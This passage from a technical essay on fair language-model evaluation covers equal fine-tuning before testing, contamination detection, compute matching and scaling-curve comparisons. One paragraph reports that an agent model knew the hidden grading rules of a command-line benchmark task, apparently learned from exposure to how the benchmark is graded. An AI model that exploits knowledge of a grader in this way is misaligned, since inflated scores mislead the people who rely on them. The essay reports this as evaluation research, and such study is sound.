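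Results on five harder benchmarks were mixed. The gap nearly vanished on GPQA (from 1.4 points to 0.2) and MuSR (from 1.5 to 0.0). On BBH it fell from 2.5 to 1.5 and was no longer significant. It shrank but remained significant on MMLU-Pro (from 3.6 to 2.4) and on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark (only from 1.6 to 1.3).

The researchers suspected that their practice data did not match MMLU-Pro and MATH well enough. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, but most practice questions had four. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the gap after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant, which supports their explanation. For MATH, they suggested that the practice data contained too few typeset equations, but they didn't test this. Newer models may instead have been better at hard mathematics.

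The method also relies on fine-tuning the models to saturation, the point at which more practice stops helping. If the evaluator stops earlier, a model with a million earlier practice examples keeps part of its lead over a model with none. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that the fine-tuning was sufficient for those benchmarks.

### Giving every model the same preparation

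As a procedure for evaluators, the adjustment has five steps:

1. Choose practice data with the same task and format as the benchmark, and remove anything that overlaps with the test questions.
2. Fine-tune every model on all of this data, with the same number of passes and the same effort spent on finding a good learning rate.
3. Test at several points along the way, and add data until scores level off.
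4. Re-test every model under one evaluation protocol.
5. Report the scores from before and after fine-tuning, with model sizes and compute.

The learning rate in step 2 needs care because fine-tuning at the standard rate lowered the accuracy of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The researchers used a rate ten times smaller for these models. To check whether their settings had favoured older models, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and kept the older models' rates unchanged. The MMLU gap moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

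The procedure requires a lot of compute. Fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, compared with about 400 hours for all the testing. The evaluator also needs access to the models' weights, or at least a service that fine-tunes every model in the same way, which rules out many commercial models. The procedure also requires practice data, which may not exist for a new or specialised task. If one developer has a large private collection of such data, an evaluator may be unable to give the other models equivalent practice.

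A more serious objection is that the adjustment may erase a real advantage. A developer might train a model on excellent mathematics textbooks with exercises, making it both better at mathematics and more practised at test-like problems. If rival models catch up after 600,000 practice examples, the adjustment attributes the whole lead to practice, even though anyone using the models without fine-tuning would have been better off with the first one. The adjustment doesn't remove every difference, however. Models with more compute still scored higher afterwards, and the regression explained 99 per cent of the variation on MMLU.

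### Potential and performance

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) accept that equal fine-tuning measures what they call a model's potential, not the performance a user gets. They recommend reporting potential alongside ordinary scores. They applied equal fine-tuning to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, and examined how closely the benchmarks agreed on which models were better.

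They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76 per cent of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88 per cent after. A team choosing a model to fine-tune can therefore treat a ranking of fine-tuned models on one task as a fair guide to their ranking on another.

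Greater agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate, because rankings could also agree more if fine-tuning erased real specialist strengths. The best evidence against this comes from a test run before any fine-tuning. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so the adjusted rankings reflect differences between the models that existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks that behaved oddly in fine-tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, so the improvement in agreement may be smaller on benchmarks in general.

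The choice of practice data can greatly affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator could therefore change a ranking by picking a dataset that suits one of the models.

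Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no practice set. The model first learns the format through reinforcement learning on a single solved example. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the most common one among its 32 attempts. The choice of example changed accuracy on MATH-500 by less than 1 point. In one trial on GSM8K, the whole process took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for conventional fine-tuning.

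Both stages are necessary on unfamiliar tasks. On a medical diagnosis test, one model trained without the solved example learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93 per cent of the time, because it was rewarded simply for giving matching answers. The method is also unsuitable for writing code, because two correct programs rarely match.

Wang and Heckel used their method to re-examine models that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the original papers, these models led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared after equal preparation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead even after equal preparation. In a similar test with a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a gap of 49.4 points on MATH-500 shrank to 5.8.

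Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This goes a little too far, because their preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training that some of the fine-tuned models had received. What that earlier training changed inside the models remains unknown. But the results do show that the base model can reach a similar level with little extra training, which matters to anyone considering a more elaborate method.

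Equal preparation also has theoretical support. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that under current benchmarks this game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer could always gain by changing only its own strategy. If models are tuned equally before the test, then under what the paper calls mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. Developers would then have less reason to prepare for particular tests.

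### Signs that a model has seen the questions

Giving every model the same fine-tuning does not fix contamination, because a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers is likely to retain them through further training. Developers have the training corpus, so they can check it for contamination directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. Exact matching alone would not have been enough, because a reworded question can often get past filters that look for shared runs of words (*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, 2026).

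Outsiders rarely have the corpus, so they test the model's memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each mathematics problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
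| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems. The Llama column shows that the missing text was hard to guess. The last two rows provide a further check, because neither set of problems existed when Qwen2.5-Math came out in 2024, and it completed none of them. The AIME comparison is small (six problems out of 30 against none), but together with the MATH-500 result it leaves little doubt that the model had seen many of the older problems. Long excerpts can produce false positives, since both models completed some AIME 2025 problems exactly when 80 per cent of each problem was visible.

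Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains from random rewards to contamination. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but did not improve reliably with random ones.

The experiment supports their account but doesn't prove it, because being new to the model isn't the only way long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics. The researchers also had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one, since the model hardly ever got the exact decimal answer. Memorisation by Qwen also can't explain the gains that Chen and colleagues saw on Llama. Even so, MATH-500 is a poor choice for testing a new training method on Qwen2.5.

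Wang and Heckel's results need the same caution. Much of their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, and rewarding a model for its most common answer could also bring out answers it has memorised. This is less of a concern for their Llama result.

### Freshly written questions

A parallel test is a set of new questions of the same kind as the old ones. A lower score on the new set may mean that the model had memorised old questions, but it may also mean that the new ones are harder. A reference model that cannot have seen the old questions helps to separate the two:

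excess drop = (old − new for the suspect model) − (old − new for the reference model)

Suppose the suspect model falls from 80 to 65 per cent and the reference model from 60 to 55. The excess drop is 15 − 5 = 10 points, a rough estimate of how much memorisation added to the suspect model's old score.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0. Qin, Xie and colleagues take these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign that the models had become too specialised in the original tasks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, which could account for part of both drops, and there was no reference model to check this. Whatever the cause, Kimi-K3.1-Pro still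 leads on the altered tasks, by 5.5 points instead of 8.0.

They found much stronger evidence in base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in order, with their answers, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original. Over many runs it reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

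Qin and colleagues then recalculated the average scores over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last among the four models, but neither ranking is evidence of how it compares with the others. It could probably have solved many of the reproduced questions without having seen them, and the recalculation gives it no credit for that. On HumanEval its score falls from 100 to 3.66 per cent, which is not a credible estimate of its programming ability. Scoring all four models only on questions that none of them reproduced would be fairer, but would leave at most six HumanEval problems.

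The continuation test can give both false positives and false negatives. All four models reproduced between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of WinoGrande, but the benchmark's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model that sees one can write the other without having memorised it. A model that reproduces nothing may still have been trained on the questions.

Contamination may raise a score without explaining most of it. *From Small to Large* (2026) sorted the questions in three medical benchmarks by whether each model could reconstruct them and whether it answered them correctly. Each model both reconstructed and correctly answered between 6.9 and 25.2 per cent of the questions, and correctly answered another 55.9 to 71.0 per cent that it could not reconstruct. Most of the correct answers therefore show no sign of memorisation. The differences between models are less reliable, because the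 models that reconstructed the most questions also generally had the highest scores.

### How long a new test stays clean

A new test protects against contamination only for a while. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the organisers of a leaderboard that opened in June 2024 considered GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, free of contamination because access to it was restricted. In November 2026, Qin and colleagues found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 34.6 per cent of GPQA's main set, including the answers.

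New questions don't remove the effect of training on the test task. A model trained on thousands of older competition problems has an advantage on this year's competition, even though the new questions can't have been in its training data. Similarly, newer models scored 1.4 points higher than older ones on GPQA at equal compute, and equal fine-tuning removed nearly all of the gap. New questions are enough to compare models as they are, but comparing their potential also requires equal preparation for the task.

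For agents (models that carry out tasks using tools), contamination can involve more than questions and answers. An agent with web access may find the answers online during the test, however recent the questions are. An agent may also have learned how a benchmark is graded. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, is to harmonise a melody in four parts. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for this task, the model included the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks, although the instructions never mention them. In ordinary attempts, an automatic judge found signs of such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and on 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so part of any improvement between these two versions on Terminal-Bench may come from having learned how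 the tasks are graded.

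## Matching size and compute, and comparing scaling curves

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older language models at equal pretraining compute. They could instead have matched the models on total parameters, parameters active for each token, training tokens, memory, speed or money spent. Matching models on one of these quantities usually makes them unequal on another.

Take a sparse model (a mixture-of-experts) that has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them on any token. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training the sparse model on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what a dense 30-billion model needs for the same tokens. An evaluator could defend any of three dense models as its match:

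| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 30 billion | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | 60 GB |
| Dense, same size and tokens | 30 billion | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 60 GB |
| Dense, same size and compute | 30 billion | 30 billion | 0.1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | 60 GB |
| Dense, same active size and tokens | 3 billion | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | 6 GB |

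The memory figures assume two bytes per parameter. No dense model can match the sparse one in every column. The dense model with the same size and compute is trained on only 3.3 tokens per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, found that about 20 tokens per parameter came close to the best use of a given amount of compute. The dense model would therefore be badly undertrained, and beating it would prove little.

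Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that parameters, operations and speed can rank the same models differently. In one example, the Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes each patch as a token. Widening the patches from 8 to 64 pixels raises the number of parameters by only about 10%, from 86.5 million to 95.3 million, but cuts the operations per picture from 78.5 billion to 0.93 billion and the time from 7.17 to 0.11 milliseconds. A comparison matched on parameters could therefore pair two models whose compute differs by a factor of 84.

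Matching compute can be just as unfair. Dehghani and colleagues criticise one comparison in which researchers shrank the language model BERT to match the compute of their own model. The shrunken BERT had 20 million parameters in 6 layers, while the new model had 425 million in 40 layers. Operation counts also don't reliably predict speed. Splitting large matrices into smaller ones can remove 75 per cent of a network's operations and still make it slower on a graphics processor. Dehghani and colleagues advise reporting every available measure of efficiency and limiting claims to the setup tested.

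That advice is sound, but a researcher with one training budget still has to choose a match. The choice should follow from the question:

| Question | Hold equal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which method makes the best use of a training budget? | Training compute | Processors may run one method less efficiently |
| Which method learns most from scarce data? | Distinct training tokens | One method may need many more passes over them |
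| Which model fits on a given machine? | Memory | Parameter counts mislead if the models store numbers at different precision |
| Which model responds fast enough? | Measured time on the same hardware | Software and batch size affect the result |
| Which model is cheapest to run for many users? | Money per task | Prices change |
| Does activating only part of a network help? | Active parameters and tokens in one test, total parameters and compute in another | Either test alone favours one side |

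Evaluators can settle every question before the test begins, except those about speed and running costs. Compute used at test time is a separate budget and is part of the evaluation protocol.

### Sparse against dense

When a sparse and a dense model perform equally well, which one counts as more efficient can depend on whether compute or memory is measured. DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, performed on a par with a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. It had 2.8 times fewer active parameters, which reduces computation, but 2.3 times as many parameters in total, which increases memory use.

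In a small experiment, whether a sparse model beat a dense one depended on whether they were matched on active neurons per token or on total parameters. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained language models of about 80 million parameters on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is left choosing between (lower is better). Their main design, a sparse model with a compact router (the part that chooses the experts), reached 33.93 at best. A dense model with the same number of active neurons per token reached 34.49, and one with the same total number of parameters reached 29.36.

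The compact-router design's narrow win at equal active size is not reliable. Across five versions of it, each trained from three random starts, perplexity ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, and the dense model's 34.49 falls inside that range. A sparse model with a standard router did better, at 32.76, but that router has 5.3 times as many parameters and so adds computation. The dense model's win at equal total size is much clearer. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, that model does only about 1.3 times as much total arithmetic per token as the sparse model. Ternovtsii and Bilak consider its win unsurprising because it does 93 times more computation, but their figure covers only the feed-forward layers, which the experts replace. The attention and output layers are the same in both models and account for most of the computation at this size.

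Larger studies find a real advantage for sparse models at equal compute per token. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. In each sparse model, they activated just enough experts to equal the size of the dense model's feed-forward layer, for example four experts that were each a quarter of its size. Even poorly configured sparse models often beat the dense ones at 50 million or more active parameters, but sparse models lost in every setting at 10 or 20 million.

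The threshold depended on compute. When the researchers gave the 10- and 20-million-parameter models 20 and 5 times more data, respectively, their compute came close to that of the 50-million-parameter models, and so did their results. A team that tested only very small models on little data would have rejected a method that works at larger scale.

*Slicing and Dicing* also has good evidence about why sparse models win this comparison. Splitting a dense feed-forward layer into smaller pieces, while keeping every piece active and the total number of parameters the same, made performance worse. Adding inactive experts improved performance, even when the feed-forward parameters outnumbered the active ones by 128 to 1. The gain therefore comes from extra parameters, which the dense model in a compute-matched comparison does not have.

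Dehghani and colleagues objected to matching total parameters because it hides the strength of sparse models. In their comparison, a dense model of the same total size always won. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, showed that a sparse model can win if the compute it saves is used for more training. After tuning the shape of both kinds of model, they compared them at equal compute and the same total size, about 2 billion parameters. Sparse models won when between about 15 and 48 per cent of their parameters were active, and did best at about 20 per cent.

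The best sparse model's error on held-out text was 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's, but the sparse model had trained on 4.6 times as many tokens. Its advantage also depends on measuring compute in operations rather than processor time. Sparse training tends to use processors less efficiently, so Li, Xuyang and colleagues trained a second dense model with nearly twice the compute, and its error was 0.0049 bits per character lower than the sparse model's. If sparse training ran at about half the efficiency of dense training, the second dense model would have the lower error at equal processor time.

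To equalise data as well, they trained sparse models on the dense model's tokens, repeated several times. The sparse models did better on held-out text than dense ones with the same compute. The evidence from benchmarks is weaker because the published table of 16 tests compares 7-billion-parameter sparse models only with a dense model given 1.9 times their compute. The sparse model with fresh data won 12 of the tests despite using less compute. The one with repeated data won four, tied one and lost 11. Its MMLU score fell from 32.9 to 24.6 per cent, about the level of random guessing. The claim that sparse models do better with strictly equal resources therefore rests mainly on how well they predict text.

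For someone choosing a model, the available hardware may matter more than these results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a dense 14-billion-parameter model with a sparse 30-billion-parameter model, of which 3 billion parameters are active, for reinforcement learning on eight H100 processors. The sparse model needs less computation per token and has more capacity, but the dense one needs less memory, trains more stably and works with standard reinforcement-learning software.

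### When the data runs out

"Equal tokens" can mean equal numbers of distinct tokens or equal numbers processed, counting repeats. Switching from one meaning to the other reverses the result of another comparison, between autoregressive and masked diffusion language models. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, predicts each token from those before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in the text. Earlier studies had reported that diffusion models needed up to 16 times more compute to predict text as well as autoregressive models.

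Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, pointed out that those studies showed the models each token only once. More compute therefore always came with more data, and nobody could tell which of the two diffusion needed. They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. Autoregressive models performed better at the compute that standard scaling laws recommend. With further passes they began to overfit, and diffusion models overtook them. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive result came after 50 passes and the best diffusion result after 500.

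To describe how repeated data loses value, Prabhudesai and colleagues used an existing formula:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(P − 1)/R))

U is the number of distinct tokens, P is the number of passes over them, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would help the same kind of model as much as the repeated data does. R, which is fitted from experiments, sets how quickly repetition stops helping, and is about 15 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. With 100 passes over 100 million tokens, both kinds of model process 10 billion tokens, but D′ is about 1.6 billion tokens for an autoregressive model and 9.1 billion for a diffusion model.

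Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal with larger models in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They fixed the total at 96 billion training tokens and varied how many were distinct. At 1 billion parameters, diffusion models overtook autoregressive models during training with 0.5 to 1.5 billion distinct tokens. With more distinct tokens, they did not overtake them before training ended.

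They also compared sparse and dense versions trained for 96 epochs on 1 billion distinct tokens. Among autoregressive models, a sparse model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, did worse than dense models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. This reversed the advantage that *Slicing and Dicing* found for sparse models at matched compute. Among diffusion models, the sparse version generally performed between the two dense ones.

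Both groups trained the two kinds of model with the same settings, which had originally been tuned for autoregressive models. That should have favoured the autoregressive models, but the settings may not have protected them enough against overfitting. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that autoregressive models matched or exceeded diffusion's data efficiency when trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay. Ni and colleagues also tried dropout and found that it helped but did not close the gap. It is still unclear whether diffusion itself is better for scarce data or autoregressive models simply need different settings when data repeats.

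### Comparing whole curves

All these verdicts changed with scale, data or both. Nezhurina and colleagues use scaling curves to solve this problem. Their main example compares CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. The main test is ImageNet classification without training on ImageNet's labels.

The method has six steps:

1. Train each procedure at many sizes and with many amounts of data. Nezhurina and colleagues used 15 model configurations and 11 amounts of data, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion picture-caption pairs. They searched for a good batch size, learning rate and warm-up period for each run.
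2. Calculate the compute of every run and, at each level of compute, keep the run with the lowest error.
3. Fit a curve to these best runs.
4. Leave the largest runs out of the fit and check how well the curve predicts them.
5. Calculate an interval around each prediction.
6. Compare the procedures at equal compute, then repeat the comparison with other datasets and tests.

Step 2 keeps only the best runs so that the result doesn't depend on an unsuitable choice of model size. For a given amount of compute, a model may be too large for the data it has seen or too small to benefit from more data. The comparison should use each procedure's own best combination of model size and amount of data.

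Using checkpoints from one long run instead of separate shorter runs can also distort the result. Training normally ends with a falling learning rate, which improves the model, and a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not had this benefit. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a separate run for each amount of data in their main comparison. They then repeated the study at a constant learning rate, taking all the measurements for each model size from a single run, and found the same trend. They report that this cut compute by 98 per cent, but their list of processor hours shows a cut of about 64 per cent on one dataset, perhaps because it covers a different set of runs.

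The curve in step 3 has this form:

L(C) = A(C + B)^(−α) + E

L is the error rate and C is the compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A and α set the height and steepness of the part of the error that compute can remove. B flattens the curve at very low compute, where no model can do much worse than guessing.

For CLIP trained on the dataset DataComp-1.4B, the fit gave A = 57.862, α = 0.227 and E = 0.111, with compute in GFLOPs (billions of operations). B is about 10⁸ GFLOPs, if the printed value of 18.4 is a natural logarithm. This reading gives an error of about 100 per cent at zero compute, as it should for guessing among 1,000 classes. At 10¹² GFLOPs, B hardly matters and the predicted error is

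57.862 × (10¹²)^(−0.227) + 0.111 ≈ 0.220

or an accuracy of 78.0 per cent. For MaMMUT, the fit gave A = 79.970, α = 0.233 and E = 0.076. Its higher A makes it worse at low compute, and its lower E makes it better at high compute. These are the accuracies that the two curves give, calculated from the rounded parameters:

| Compute (GFLOPs) | CLIP | MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| 10¹⁰ | 57.9% | 55.2% |
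| 10¹¹ | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 10¹² | 78.0% | 79.6% |

A team that tested both procedures at 10¹⁰ GFLOPs would choose CLIP, and a team that tested them at 10¹² would choose MaMMUT. Both teams could have matched the data and compute perfectly. (The paper's compute figures equal the operations in one forward pass times the number of samples, so the full cost of training would be about three times higher for both procedures.)

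The curves crossed between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs for ImageNet and for finding pictures from captions, on all three of DataComp-1.4B, Re-LAION-1.4B and DFN-1.4B. This agreement is good evidence that the crossing doesn't depend on one particular dataset, though the DFN-1.4B measurements stop at about 10¹¹ GFLOPs and MaMMUT's lead beyond that point is extrapolated. The curves crossed much earlier, at about 10⁹ GFLOPs, when the models were fine-tuned to label every part of a picture, so evaluators can't apply a crossing point from one kind of task to another.

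The same curves can compare datasets. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Nezhurina and colleagues list among their main findings that DFN-1.4B had an advantage over the other two datasets with both procedures, on both ImageNet and caption search. But DFN's makers chose its images with a filtering model they had fine-tuned on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the source of the caption-search test. Some of DFN's lead may therefore come from its resemblance to these tests, and matching compute does not correct for that.

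Scaling curves have cast doubt on other claimed improvements. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that others had presented as better, scaled about the same as CLIP or slightly worse when Nezhurina and colleagues trained both on the same data. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to 457 models that handle several kinds of input. They found no inherent advantage in processing pictures with a separate encoder before combining them with text, and models without one did better at low parameter counts. Curves can also reveal an advantage, as when Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* that vision models trained without captions improved more than CLIP as data and model size grew.

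### How well the forecasts held

A scaling curve is useful beyond the measured range only if it predicts larger runs. For step 4, Nezhurina and colleagues first fitted the curves to runs below 2.5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs and predicted six larger ones:

| Held-out run | Measured accuracy | Forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/16, 3.07 billion pairs | 76.1% | 74.7% (73.8–75.5) |
| CLIP L/14, 3.07 billion pairs | 76.6% | 75.3% (74.4–76.2) |
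| CLIP H/14, 3.07 billion pairs | 78.4% | 77.3% (76.1–78.4) |
| MaMMUT L/14, 1.28 billion pairs | 74.9% | 74.3% (73.7–74.8) |
| MaMMUT L/14, 3.07 billion pairs | 78.4% | 77.3% (76.5–78.1) |
| MaMMUT H/14, 3.07 billion pairs | 79.4% | 79.7% (78.7–80.7) |

The letters and numbers give the size of the vision network and its patches. Every forecast is within 1.4 points of the result, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But four of the six results fall outside their 95 per cent intervals, when only about one in twenty should.

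The way the intervals were calculated helps to explain this. Nezhurina and colleagues estimated how uncertain the fitted parameters were and worked out how much that uncertainty moved the curve:

interval = forecast ± t × √(JᵀΣJ)

J measures how the forecast changes with each parameter, Σ describes the parameters' joint uncertainty, and t is the usual multiplier for a 95 per cent interval. This interval covers the position of the curve. A new run's score also scatters around the curve, so an interval for that score would need the variance of the scatter added under the square root. Both intervals assume that the curve's formula is correct.

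The choice of formula for a scaling curve can shift its predictions by more than the difference between the procedures being compared. When Nezhurina and colleagues left out E, the curve predicted 82.5 per cent for MaMMUT H/14, which scored 79.4. That error of 3.1 points is about twice the gap between the CLIP and MaMMUT curves at 10¹² GFLOPs. Testing on held-out runs revealed the error, so this step is essential.

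Nezhurina and colleagues then forecast the scores of two runs of 12.8 billion pairs. For CLIP L/14, they forecast 79.6 per cent (78.8 to 80.4), and DataComp had reported 79.2. For MaMMUT L/14, they forecast 82.0 per cent (81.5 to 82.6), but the model they trained and released scored 80.3. They attribute the shortfall to repetition, because that run repeated its 1.4 billion pairs about nine times, while the curves came from runs with fewer than three repetitions.

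Repetition may have contributed to the shortfall but doesn't fully explain it, because CLIP's run repeated the same dataset just as often and fell only 0.4 points short, compared with 1.7 for MaMMUT. Repetition may harm caption learning more, but nobody has tested this with a run on 12.8 billion distinct pairs.

The fit may also have been too optimistic. Nezhurina and colleagues made a second forecast by estimating the best amount of data for each compute budget and fitting a curve of error against data. At the compute of the released MaMMUT model, this method gave 79.9 per cent, with an interval of 79.5 to 80.4. That interval contains the measured 80.3 and does not overlap with the interval from the first forecast. In the second forecast, MaMMUT's predicted lead over CLIP is only 0.4 points, and the intervals for MaMMUT and CLIP overlap.

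These forecasts also extended to less than twice the compute of the study's largest runs, so they provide little evidence about results at a hundred times the compute. The finding that MaMMUT overtakes CLIP is well supported because it comes from measured runs and recurs across datasets. The size of MaMMUT's lead beyond those runs remains uncertain.

Longer extrapolations can work for some quantities. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 language models and used small ones to predict the loss (the error in predicting text) of runs needing 300 times more compute. To predict the average error on 17 benchmark tasks to within 1 point, they needed larger models, and the target run used only about 20 times more compute. Errors on individual tasks were harder to predict. Loss can therefore be compared over longer extrapolations than benchmark scores, but it is of less practical interest. The two measures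 can also favor different training data. Ni and colleagues got their lowest loss from medium-quality data but better benchmark results from high-quality data.

Gadre and colleagues also worked out how to allow for models that developers deliberately train on more data than is efficient, to make them smaller and cheaper to run. With M for the number of tokens per parameter, their curve is

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

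where a, b, η and E are fitted. Changing M raises or lowers the curve but leaves the exponent η the same. Two of their target runs show why this matters. A 1.4-billion model trained on 900 billion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10²¹ operations, and a 6.9-billion model trained on 138 billion takes about 5.7 × 10²¹. Their compute is similar, but the smaller model has about 640 tokens per parameter and the larger one 20. A higher loss for the smaller model would partly reflect its developers' decision to save on running costs, and would not by itself show that their method was worse.

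### Turning a gap into compute

A lead of 1.6 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute it would take to produce the same lead. The compute-equivalent gain, G, answers this. It is the factor by which the compute of an older procedure must grow to match the newer one:

L_old(G × C) = L_new(C)

With the formula for L, and with A, B, α and E taken from the older procedure's curve, this becomes

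G = ([A / (L_new(C) − E)]^(1/α) − B) / C

At 10¹² GFLOPs, MaMMUT's predicted error is 0.204. CLIP's curve reaches that error at about 2.04 × 10¹² GFLOPs, so MaMMUT's gain is about 2.0. At 10¹¹ GFLOPs the gain is 1.0, and at 10¹⁰ it is about 0.7, so CLIP needs less compute than MaMMUT there to reach the same error. A claim that a method is "worth twice the compute" is therefore incomplete without the scale and the test.

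The measure becomes unstable where the curves are nearly flat. The large MaMMUT run's forecast accuracy of 82.0 per cent gives a gain of 2.9. Its measured accuracy of 80.3 per cent gives 1.1, or about 1.4 after allowing for CLIP's own shortfall at the same level of repetition. A difference of 1.7 points in accuracy removes most of the gain. Further out, at about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ GFLOPs, MaMMUT's curve drops below the lowest error that CLIP's curve can reach, and the gain becomes infinite. That result is an artefact of two values of E that nobody can measure directly.

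Publications often report such a gain without using the term. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that OLMoE, a sparse language model with 7 billion parameters and 1 billion active, can outperform dense models trained with six to seven times more compute. This would be a gain of at least six for the complete system, but it measures the value of sparsity only if the dense models had equally good data and training recipes.

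### Models a hundredfold apart

Often the only available models differ a hundredfold in compute, and the training runs needed to fit a scaling curve would take too much compute. The study of CLIP, MaMMUT and their datasets took 2.27 million processor hours, about 64 times as many as training the final MaMMUT model took. Commercial developers rarely release enough comparable models for outsiders to fit a curve.

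When compute isn't matched, a higher score for the smaller model still shows that it has some other advantage, large enough to outweigh the difference in compute. If the larger model scores higher, its lead may come entirely from compute, so the comparison offers no evidence for its method.

An evaluator can then ask whether the larger model's lead is bigger than compute would explain. Suppose that a small model has an error rate of 40 per cent and a rival trained with 100 times the compute has 12 per cent. Assume that the error has a floor of 10 per cent and that the rest falls with an exponent α between 0.15 and 0.30. The small model's method, given 100 times more compute, would reach between

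10 + 30 × 100^(−0.30) ≈ 17.5 per cent and 10 + 30 × 100^(−0.15) ≈ 25.0 per cent

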